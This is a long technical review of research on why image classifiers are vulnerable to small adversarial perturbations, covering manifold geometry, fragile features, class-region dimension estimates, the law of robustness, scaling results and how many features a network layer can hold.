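Adversarial training didn't solve the problem in a similar task with two parallel planes. The training set had 450 points, spaced so that balls of radius 1 around them covered both planes. At codimension 500, these balls fill at most 0.7% of the region within distance 1 of the planes, by a volume bound, and attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on the same data, so a classifier doesn't need training examples throughout this region if it extends its answers sensibly.

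If unconstrained directions matter, attacks that stay on the data manifold should be much less effective. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested this on a visual task with a known manifold and practically unlimited training data. Confining the attacks to the manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were near the true class boundary, on images that people also find difficult.

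Training with random noise had a similar effect in this task, although it had helped little in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be due to the size of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary to cause errors 1% of the time, and noise that large may hide what the network needs to classify photographs. Sutton and colleagues found that training with large noise on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy a lot without making the networks much harder to attack.

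Attacks can fool a network without leaving the data manifold, though leaving it is easier. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) compared attacks on and off the manifold, using generative models to approximate it for letters, digits and clothing. Ordinary attacks left the manifold and remained about as effective with more training data. Attacks confined to the manifold also succeeded, but less often as training data increased, just as test errors become rarer. In the concentric-spheres task, the search also found errors without leaving the data's own sphere, which had 499 intrinsic dimensions.

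### Training can prefer a fragile solution

Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro (2023) proved that training can choose a fragile network even when a robust one of the same design would fit the data. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres μᵢ of length √d, and each cluster has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Two simple classifiers show what is at stake:

- The linear score Σ yᵢ(μᵢ·x)/d gives the right label at every centre. Its slope is √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) away.
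- A network with one ReLU unit per cluster can add up yᵢ·max(0, μᵢ·x/d − ½). Each unit stays off until the input is close enough to its own cluster, so no change shorter than √d/2 can reverse the label of a centre.

With 100 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, these distances are 5.5 and 28, while the centres are 78 apart. Frei and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with very small steps end up about as fragile as the linear score, however wide they are. The networks classify new points accurately, but the same change, with a length of order √(d/k), can fool them on almost any input of a given class.

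The result depends on the type of unit. Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that training on the same kind of data produces a robust network. So gradient descent isn't always biased toward fragile solutions. No one has proved that it is for deep networks trained on real images.

Another possible explanation is that robust classifiers are less accurate. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that the loss of accuracy can be small if a classifier's boundary can take any shape. The paper compares the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attacks of size ε with the one that makes the fewest errors without an attack. Their boundaries differ in position by at most a constant times ε when the second classifier's boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times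 √ε when it may have corners.

This theorem has limited relevance to images, because its constant can grow in proportion to d and it assumes that data can occur everywhere in the region. The finite-sample version needs about ε^(−Cd) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3, which is more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ for ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072.

### Features that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. They defined a feature as a function f of the input x, and used labels y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst small change to every input. For example, a faint texture could be useful but not robustly useful if it is slightly more common in cats than in dogs and an attacker can easily add or remove it. Ordinary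 training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, including such a texture.

They tested the idea by relabelling CIFAR-10. They made a small adversarial change to each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled the changed image with that class. To a person, most of the labels were now wrong. For example, a clear picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

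In a second version, the target was always the next class in the list, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that relied on that content would do worse than guessing on normal images. The new network still classified 43.7% of normal images correctly, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also predict their class.

Some attacks work differently. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial changes that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and a network trained on the relabelled images failed to learn the real classes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that fragile features were largely useless for other kinds of training, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image, while robust features remained useful. Fragile features may therefore be predictive mainly when a network learns labels from one dataset.

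### Which explanations are compatible?

Accumulation and the √d ratio explain why steep slopes make errors easy to reach by design and hard to hit by chance, wherever the slopes come from. The proposed sources of those slopes lead to different predictions:

| Source of the steep slopes | Do attacks transfer to a network with other starting weights? | Do smaller starting weights help? | Can relabelled attacks teach the real classes? |
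|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights left over in unused directions | No | Yes | No |
| Training's preference on clustered data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predictive but fragile features | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

Leftover random weights can't be the whole explanation, because attacks made for one network often fool another. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples made for a different network caused errors 40.9% of the time. The relabelling experiment also suggests that something else is involved, since leftover weights contain no information about the classes. But leftover weights could still explain attacks like Nakkiran's, and a single attack can use both kinds of direction.

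Training's bias and fragile features may be two descriptions of the same thing. In the cluster example, the linear score is a useful but fragile feature, and training tends to produce a network that behaves like this score rather than one that recognises each cluster separately. Interference between overlapping features could also contribute to steep slopes.

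## Do networks assign too much of the input space to each class?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that networks are easy to fool because each class takes up far too much of the space of possible images. It is well supported that, in ordinary networks, every class lies close to almost any image. But the very high dimensions the paper reports for the classes come largely from the random noise in which its sampling starts, and a high dimension doesn't imply a large volume or a fragile network.

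### The perceptual manifold

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of images to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

{ x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c for image x. Despite its name, the set is a solid region, not a thin surface. The researchers sampled it by gradient ascent:

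1. Start from pure noise, with every pixel value uniformly random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases ln p(c | x).
3. Move any value that has left the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the confidence passes 90%.

They collected up to a million samples per region and estimated the dimension with the participation ratio and TwoNN. The TwoNN estimates for these regions are lower bounds, because they were still rising as the sample grew.

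| Network | Pixel values | Region: participation ratio | Region: TwoNN | Photographs: participation ratio | Photographs: TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
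| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 | – |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 | about 10 | about 24 |

CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. It has no fixed classes, so in place of a class the researchers used the region of all images that score at least 0.6 against a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom". A prompt of random letters gave a region of about the same dimension, and samples from both regions looked like noise. But photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple prompt that describes them, and white noise scores about 0.25. The region above 0.6 therefore contains few, if any, of the photographs in the comparison.

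Salvatore and colleagues use "exponential misalignment" for the gap between the region a network assigns to a class and the photographs that belong to it. They argue that because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, a network accepts as cats exponentially many images that people would reject. A region that fills so much of the space must also come close to any given image, which would explain adversarial examples.

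### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise?

A million images of uniform noise would have an estimated participation ratio of 3,063 by the sample-size formula of Chun and colleagues, or about 130,800 if the images were the size of the ImageNet pictures. The two standard networks have almost exactly these values. Their samples also have a variance of about 0.1 in most directions, close to the 0.083 of uniform noise, and they have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

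This happens because a tiny change to the input is enough to make a standard network confident, so each sample is still mostly its starting noise. A longer ascent would lower the ratio. For example, suppose the ascent adds a change that varies equally along 10 fixed directions and doesn't depend on the starting noise. If the mean squared length of the change is 1, the true participation ratio of the samples is 3,058. It falls to 2,144 when the mean squared length is 10 and to 122 when it is 100.

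An informal critique, a newsletter post from August 2026, reports that starting from a uniform colour instead of noise gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a TwoNN estimate of about 13. A uniform colour is determined by three numbers, its amounts of red, green and blue. By Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can't increase intrinsic dimension. An ascent step satisfies this condition within each linear region of a ReLU network, and jumps between a finite number of regions don't add dimensions. Samples that start from uniform colours therefore have at most three intrinsic dimensions, whatever the shape of the class region.

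The post's author calls it an early version, so its exact figures deserve little weight. But the theorem supports the post's main objection, that the estimates depend on the starting images, so neither 3 nor 3,060 measures the region itself.

### Dimension, size and volume

In the strict mathematical sense, every non-empty perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions. If a network's confidence varies continuously and exceeds 90% at some image, it also exceeds 90% at every sufficiently close image, so the manifold contains a small ball. The same is true of the images that people recognise as cats, because nobody stops seeing a cat when each pixel changes imperceptibly. A classifier that resists every change up to a given length must assign the whole ball of that radius around each image to the same class, so robustness requires full-dimensional classes.

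The two estimators measure how samples spread over different directions and ignore scale, so shrinking all distances by a factor of 100 leaves both estimates unchanged. A million copies of one cat photograph, each with its own faint noise, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, even though people would recognise the cat in every copy.

The critique makes a similar point about the comparison with people. Photographs are only a small part of what people can recognise, which also includes pictures with noise over or around them. According to the critique, including such pictures raised both estimates to about 250, which is the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

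A high participation ratio doesn't imply a large volume either. A network can't give two classes more than 90% confidence at once, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap and fill at most a tenth of the cube on average. Yet all ten have a ratio near 3,060. A region made of thin tubes or scattered specks could lie close to every image while filling almost none of the cube.

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to connect dimension with distance. They replace the class region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point of the cube, and calculate its expected squared distance from another random point:

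(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. If R is less than √(d/6), the expression simplifies to

D/6 − 2R√(d/6) + R²

The dimension d now appears only in a term multiplied by R, so it has little effect if the ellipsoid is small. With D = 3,072, the expected squared distance is 512 to a single point and 468 to a full-dimensional ellipsoid of radius 1.

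In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The researchers drew the half-axes from between 6 and 30, but half the cube's diagonal is only 27.7. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with such half-axes has more than 10²⁵⁰ times the cube's volume, so it can't represent one of ten classes inside the cube.

### Are all classes close to every image?

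An earlier study with two of the same authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), measured class regions in a way that depends less on the starting point. The researchers took a random flat slice through an image of another class and searched within it for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% confidence. They then found how many dimensions a slice needs for this search to succeed. In a space of D dimensions, two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so if slices of d* dimensions are just large enough, the region's effective dimension is D − d*.

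For CIFAR-10, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, so slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough. Retraining the network from new random weights gave consistent results, and the distribution of starting images made no difference.

A region's effective dimension depends on how large the region looks from the starting image. A ball of radius 1 at the typical distance of 22.6 has an effective dimension of only about 6, although it extends in all 3,072 directions. But if a class fills everything on one side of a flat cut, its effective dimension is close to 3,072 however far away the cut is. The result therefore shows that almost any moderately large slice contains points from each class, but not that a small change to the image is enough to reach them.

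In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that altered the network's answer. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary grew smoothly and slowly from one direction to the next. It was usually also small along random directions between these 50, at least where the boundary lay within the range of valid pixel values.

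For an ordinary network, the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, but for an adversarially trained one they became noticeable at about the twentieth. If the boundaries with the nine other classes were all flat, an exact search would find at most nine perpendicular directions. The boundaries therefore probably curve, which agrees with the researchers' separate measurements of curvature.

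Small changes to a real image, in any of dozens of perpendicular directions, can therefore produce a wrong answer. Small changes can also produce a particular wrong answer. In the resolution study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could force a chosen class with about two to four times the mean squared change needed to produce a wrong answer of any class. These results support the claim that classes come close to one another around real images, and they don't depend on an estimate of 3,060 dimensions.

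### The trend across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks that were more accurate under attack had perceptual manifolds with lower estimated dimension. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In a network with 71% accuracy, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and the samples for these three classes were recognisable. Most other samples still looked like noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

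Even a participation ratio of 250 is far above the 10 that they report for photographs. Fort and colleagues had estimated 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, which would remove the gap, but they also found that about 98 principal components explain 90% of the variance within a class. That limits the ratio to about 121, so the newer figure of 10 is more plausible.

The distance from the starting noise to the region fell as the region's dimension rose. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension and close to zero for those with the highest. When the researchers started from photographs and aimed for the truck class, the distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. This is evidence that, in robust networks, inputs confidently assigned to the wrong class lie farther from real images.

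These distances aren't the ones that matter for a standard attack, though. A standard attack changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the whole change has a squared length of at most 3.0, and the attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class has the highest probability. Ascent to 90% confidence in a chosen class is much harder, and it doesn't search for the smallest change that succeeds.

The sampling method would produce part of the correlation even if dimension had no influence on robustness. A short ascent is enough for a fragile network and leaves the noise and its high dimension almost intact, while a robust network requires a longer ascent that replaces more of the noise. The fixed 90% threshold strengthens this effect because it is well above the 60–70% confidence that robust networks usually have on images they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often exceed 95% on ordinary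 images.

A long ascent could carry different starting images in different directions without reducing the spread of the samples, so the low estimates imply that robust networks' gradients must push many starting images towards similar patterns. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) show theoretically that if a model is more robust to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it, its gradients lie approximately along the manifold. Repeated steps along such gradients would add natural-looking structure to noise. Because photographs vary mainly in a few directions, the low dimension could then be a result of robustness.

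Causation may also run from gradients to robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, and they became significantly more robust to attacks. This experiment altered the gradients, not the size of the class regions, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Using their slicing method, Fort and colleagues found that networks more resistant to random noise and other image corruptions had class regions of higher dimension. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. These results don't contradict the trend across the 18 networks, because both the measure and the type of robustness differ, but they make it unlikely that dimension alone determines how well a network resists changes to its input. None of the 18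 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. A direct test would train networks to have smaller or lower-dimensional class regions and then attack them.

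## Must a robust model be much larger than one that only fits its data?

A model that fits noisy labels with a smooth function needs far more parameters than one that merely fits them, provided the data satisfy isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke proved this "law of robustness" in 2021. The law doesn't give a minimum size for robust image classifiers, because a robust classifier doesn't have to fit the noise in its labels. Larger networks resist attacks better in practice, but researchers have often increased the training data and computation along with the size.

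### The theorem and its proof

Fitting n arbitrary numbers usually takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke asked how steep the fitted function has to be. Let σ² be the label noise, meaning the average variance of the label for a given input. Even the best possible rule has a mean squared error of σ². Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions with an error of at most σ² − ε, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Then its Lipschitz constant L very probably satisfies

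L ≳ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p)

where ≳ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. If ε and σ are both 1, the formula gives an L of about 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, and L falls to 1 only at about 154 million parameters.

The proof is simplest when the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1 and the model fits them exactly.

1. Before drawing any data, fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L and values between −1 and 1. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, which keeps smooth functions close to their average, f equals that label with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
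2. About half of the n examples have that label. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and f fits all of them with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. The probability that at least one of N such functions fits is at most N times as large. It stays tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L².
4. If the parameters have limited size, rounding them to a fine grid leaves roughly exp(p) different functions, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

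Bubeck and Sellke show that if a model f fits the data only approximately, its output must correlate with the label noise, with an average product of at least ε/4. Steps 1 to 4 then limit the chance of such a correlation.

A simple construction shows that about nd parameters are also enough. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart. The model places a bump on each training point. Each bump has the point's label as its height and falls to zero within a distance of 1/2. The bumps don't overlap, so the slope needn't exceed about 2, and storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. A smaller model can first project the points onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor, as in the law.

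The proven bounds include small constants that make them much weaker than the formula suggests. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version with a factor of 1/512. For data on a unit sphere with CIFAR-10's n and d, and a model with 50,000 parameters, it guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.06, while any function that goes from −1 to 1 on that sphere already has a constant of at least 1. Comparisons with real networks leave out the constants, and so assume that the proven bound is far from tight.

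### Label noise

No general lower bound on model size could hold without label noise, because the labels could then follow a smooth rule that a small model can compute. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If the labels were ±1 and that share were wrong at random, σ² would be 0.13, and fitting every label with L = 1 would take about 0.13nd parameters.

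The law also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training could stop once the error reaches the noise level. They cite supporting experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), which found that long adversarial training can keep improving results on attacked training images while results on attacked test images get worse. There is therefore little reason to expect the best robust networks to meet the theorem's condition of fitting the noise.

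### Isoperimetry

The factor d comes entirely from isoperimetry. If all the data lay along a line segment of length 1, a function with a slope of 2 could go from −1 to 1 and be close to each label on a substantial share of the data, so Step 1 would fail. For arbitrary data in a ball of radius 1, Wu and colleagues proved only that L is at least of order ε√(n/p). This bound exceeds a constant only if p is below about n, and fitting the noise already takes about n parameters.

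Wu and colleagues conclude that a number of parameters of order n may be enough for robustness. A weaker lower bound can't establish this, since the data might still require more parameters than the bound does. They also cite CIFAR-10 models that fit 50,000 images robustly with about a million parameters. That is 20 parameters per image, which the original law would predict if the images had an effective dimension of 20.

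A second bound, of order ε·n^(1/d), applies to models of any size because, as n grows, some training points get very close together while their noisy labels still differ. For n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, so the bound has no practical effect there, compared with 2.3 in 13 dimensions.

Some distributions fall between these cases. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave. Gaussians are log-concave, but so are Laplace distributions, whose tails are too heavy for isoperimetry. Peter proved the original rate √(nd/p) for suitably scaled log-concave data, up to a factor of √(log d), if the model has at most about 16 parameters per example. For larger models the guarantee is weaker, and a constant L requires only about n√d parameters. In 3,072 dimensions, this reduces the requirement from thousands of parameters per example to about 55, again ignoring constants.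 Peter also shows that this smaller number is enough for some log-concave distributions, at least when the model is enormously larger than the dataset.

### Bounded weights

A single number with unlimited digits can encode a whole table of answers, so the law needs a limit on the size of the parameters. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that violates the law when there is no such limit. The network divides the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the coordinates, and one adjustable parameter selects among all possible assignments of labels to cells. Up to 2^d/100 random points mostly fall in separate cells, so some setting of the parameter fits at least three quarters of their labels. The network's Lipschitz constant is of order d^1.5, whereas the law would require it to grow exponentially with d. However, the parameter has to range up to 2^(2^d), so writing it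 down takes about 2^d bits.

Computers store weights with finite precision. A network with p weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32p) functions, so ln N is at most about 22p and the law applies directly. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one, improves the tradeoff by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network.

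Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2021 that a two-layer network with m hidden units must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m) to fit n random labels, however large its weights. This is the same rate, because such a network has about md parameters. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units, with data from a sphere or a Gaussian.

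Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat boundary. Bends along different boundaries can't cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L at any bend. Enormous weights that nearly cancel can therefore be replaced by moderate ones that give the same function. Shmalo counts these functions instead of the weight settings. The argument doesn't work for smooth units, which have no sharp bends, so the conjecture remains open for most of them.

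### From steep slopes to wrong answers

A large maximum slope, L, doesn't mean that typical inputs have adversarial examples, because the function may be that steep only where inputs almost never occur. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared slope. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 also makes L ten times as large without changing any of its answers.

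von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Consider a finite set of exp(p) classifiers, with p at least n, and suppose that one of them makes fewer errors on the training data than the best of them makes on new data. Under isoperimetry and some mild conditions, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With one parameter per example this is about 1/√d, or 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions for inputs of length 1. Keeping the distance constant again takes about nd parameters. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with the width of the network. This is a closer match to adversarial robustness, but it still concerns models that overfit.

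More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied errors on attacked test data. If a model's training error is σ² − ε and an attacker can move each input by ρ, the test error under attack exceeds the training error under attack by at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)²

If the model fits every label exactly, this is σ² − L²ρ². No model can have a test error below σ², but a smooth model that has memorised the noise can withstand attacks on its training examples. Memorising noise smoothly therefore doesn't help on new inputs, and the result doesn't give a minimum number of parameters for performing well on them.

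Size alone doesn't make a model robust either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who found that models with random, untrained features stay fragile at any size, while another type becomes robust at about nd parameters.

### Predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with adversarial training experiments on MNIST by Madry and colleagues (2018). Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, the level of guessing, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 images and an assumed effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, they predicted that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks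 were too small, but called the whole comparison "highly speculative".

The predictions depend almost entirely on the effective dimension:

| Training images | Effective dimension | Basis for the dimension | Predicted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 13 | Nearest neighbours | 8 × 10⁵ |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 120 | Diffusion model, highest digit | 7 × 10⁶ |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 784 | Number of pixels | 5 × 10⁷ |
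| ImageNet, 14 million | 43 | Nearest neighbours | 6 × 10⁸ |
| ImageNet, 14 million | 2,000 | A hundredth of the pixel values | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ImageNet, 14 million | 200,000 | Number of pixel values | 3 × 10¹² |

The MNIST prediction would fall within the observed range for any effective dimension from about 3 to 50, so the agreement is weak evidence. The jump from 10% to 90% may also mark the size at which adversarial training starts to work, which isn't necessarily the size at which a network can fit noise smoothly.

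Bubeck and Sellke choose the number of dimensions less consistently for ImageNet. They cite an estimate of about 40 but assume a figure about 50 times higher. With 40 dimensions, the prediction is about 560 million parameters, which networks had already reached. The usual ImageNet benchmark has only about 1.3 million training images, which lowers the prediction further, to about 50 million parameters.

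Nearest-neighbour estimates may measure the wrong kind of dimension for this purpose. Bubeck and Sellke note that a d-dimensional sphere of radius r counts in the law as having d/r² dimensions, because a smooth function varies less over a smaller sphere. A 13-dimensional surface with a radius of 0.3 would count as having 144 dimensions. Nobody has measured the effective dimension of images in a way that accounts for radius.

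### Larger networks in practice

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) trained two larger ones and added roughly a billion images from the web. Both evaluations use AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods, which can change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

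| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |
| ViT-H/14 | about 630 million | 83.9% | 69.8% | 17% |
| ViT-g/14 | about 1 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15% |

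The larger networks are more accurate and keep more of their correct answers under attack, but their designs, training methods and data also differ. The clearest comparison is between the last two, which had the same training data. The larger one has about 60% more parameters and is 1.2 percentage points more accurate under attack.

These results are hard to explain if the law sets the limit. Adding a billion images multiplies nd by hundreds, so a network of fixed size would have to become much steeper to fit all the labels. Wang and colleagues increased the data far more than the number of parameters, and robustness improved. More data can help a network learn the true pattern, and the law applies only if the network also fits the noise.

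RobustBench, the usual leaderboard for robust image classifiers, doesn't reflect these larger ImageNet networks. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's best ImageNet result was 62.12% in July 2026 and that its newest entry dated from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 network had 75.28% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 and 93.6% without an attack, compared with the 99.5% that ordinary networks reach without one.

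### Size, data or ambiguous labels?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data separately on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with

loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Changing p affects only the first term, and changing n affects only the second. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation was to increase p and n at similar rates. The law of robustness also makes p proportional to n for a fixed L, but this match means little because the same balance holds for ordinary language models, which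 are not trained for smoothness.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 74% accuracy under attack after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their fitted accuracy curve flattens near 90%, and they estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations. That estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method could change it. The best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench has since risen by only about one percentage point.

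Ambiguity seems to explain part of the remaining error. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. This is compatible with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes, because an image can be ambiguous even if no image of another class in the dataset is close to it. If the estimate is right, ambiguous images account for about 10 of the 25 percentage points that the best network loses. The other 15 depend on the network's size, data and training, and the experiments don't show that size is the main limit.

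Reznik and colleagues found other errors that ambiguity can't explain. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to make the pictures each matched people about half the time, but their average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two answers could match. A better test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

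## How many features can a layer of a given width hold?

A layer with 12,288 dimensions has room for trillions of nearly perpendicular directions. The number of features it can use depends much more on how many are active at once and how the next layer reads them.

The online article *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions* states a popular claim in its title. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, uses 12,288 coordinates per word, and Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. The claim depends on counting each of the space's exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions as a usable concept.

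### How many directions fit?

If "nearly perpendicular" means between 89 and 91 degrees, the cosine of the angle must lie within 0.0175 of zero. In 12,288 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.009, so about 5% of pairs fall outside this range. Seven random directions form 21 pairs, of which about one on average falls outside it. The coordinate axes provide 12,288 exactly perpendicular directions, so choosing directions at random has no advantage at this tolerance.

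A looser limit gives a completely different answer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* *Hypothesis*, go through the standard calculation. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Among m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). A suitable set of m directions therefore exists whenever

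m < exp(dμ²/4)

For μ = 0.1 and d = 12,288, this allows about 2 × 10¹³ directions, with every pair between 84 and 96 degrees apart. For a billion directions, μ can be as small as about 0.082, which keeps the angles between 85.3 and 94.7 degrees.

At μ = 0.1, the exponential formula guarantees more directions than there are coordinate axes only above about 3,200 dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, it guarantees six. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors in a Few Specific Large Dimensions*, found the other standard bounds just as unhelpful at such widths. The upper bound based on the sphere's area is about 10¹³⁴ directions in 768 dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, often cited for the exponential claim, guarantees fewer than the 768 perpendicular directions that exist anyway. Luisto puts the achievable number between a thousand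 and a hundred thousand.

Deliberate constructions can pack in more directions than random choice does. One reader of the online article objected that it left out decades of work on this problem, known as spherical codes. A construction from Kerdock codes, a type of error-correcting code, gives 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions, with every pairwise angle between 89.1 and 90.9 degrees. But the popular argument is about random directions, and it is no reason to expect training to find such a precise arrangement.

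### What can a decoder recover?

A layer's activation is a sum of the directions of all active features, and different sets of features can produce the same sum even when their directions are well separated. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish all three features being active at equal strength from none being active.

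Most theories therefore assume that features are sparse, with at most k of the m features active on any input. Let aᵢ be the direction of feature i and zᵢ its strength, so the activation is x = Σ zᵢaᵢ. Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, shows that a constant times k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every such combination exactly. With suitable random directions, any 2k of them are linearly independent. Two different k-sparse lists of strengths therefore can't give the same activation, because their difference would be a nonzero combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The decoder finds the correct list by choosing the one with the smallest total absolute strength among all lists that reproduce x.

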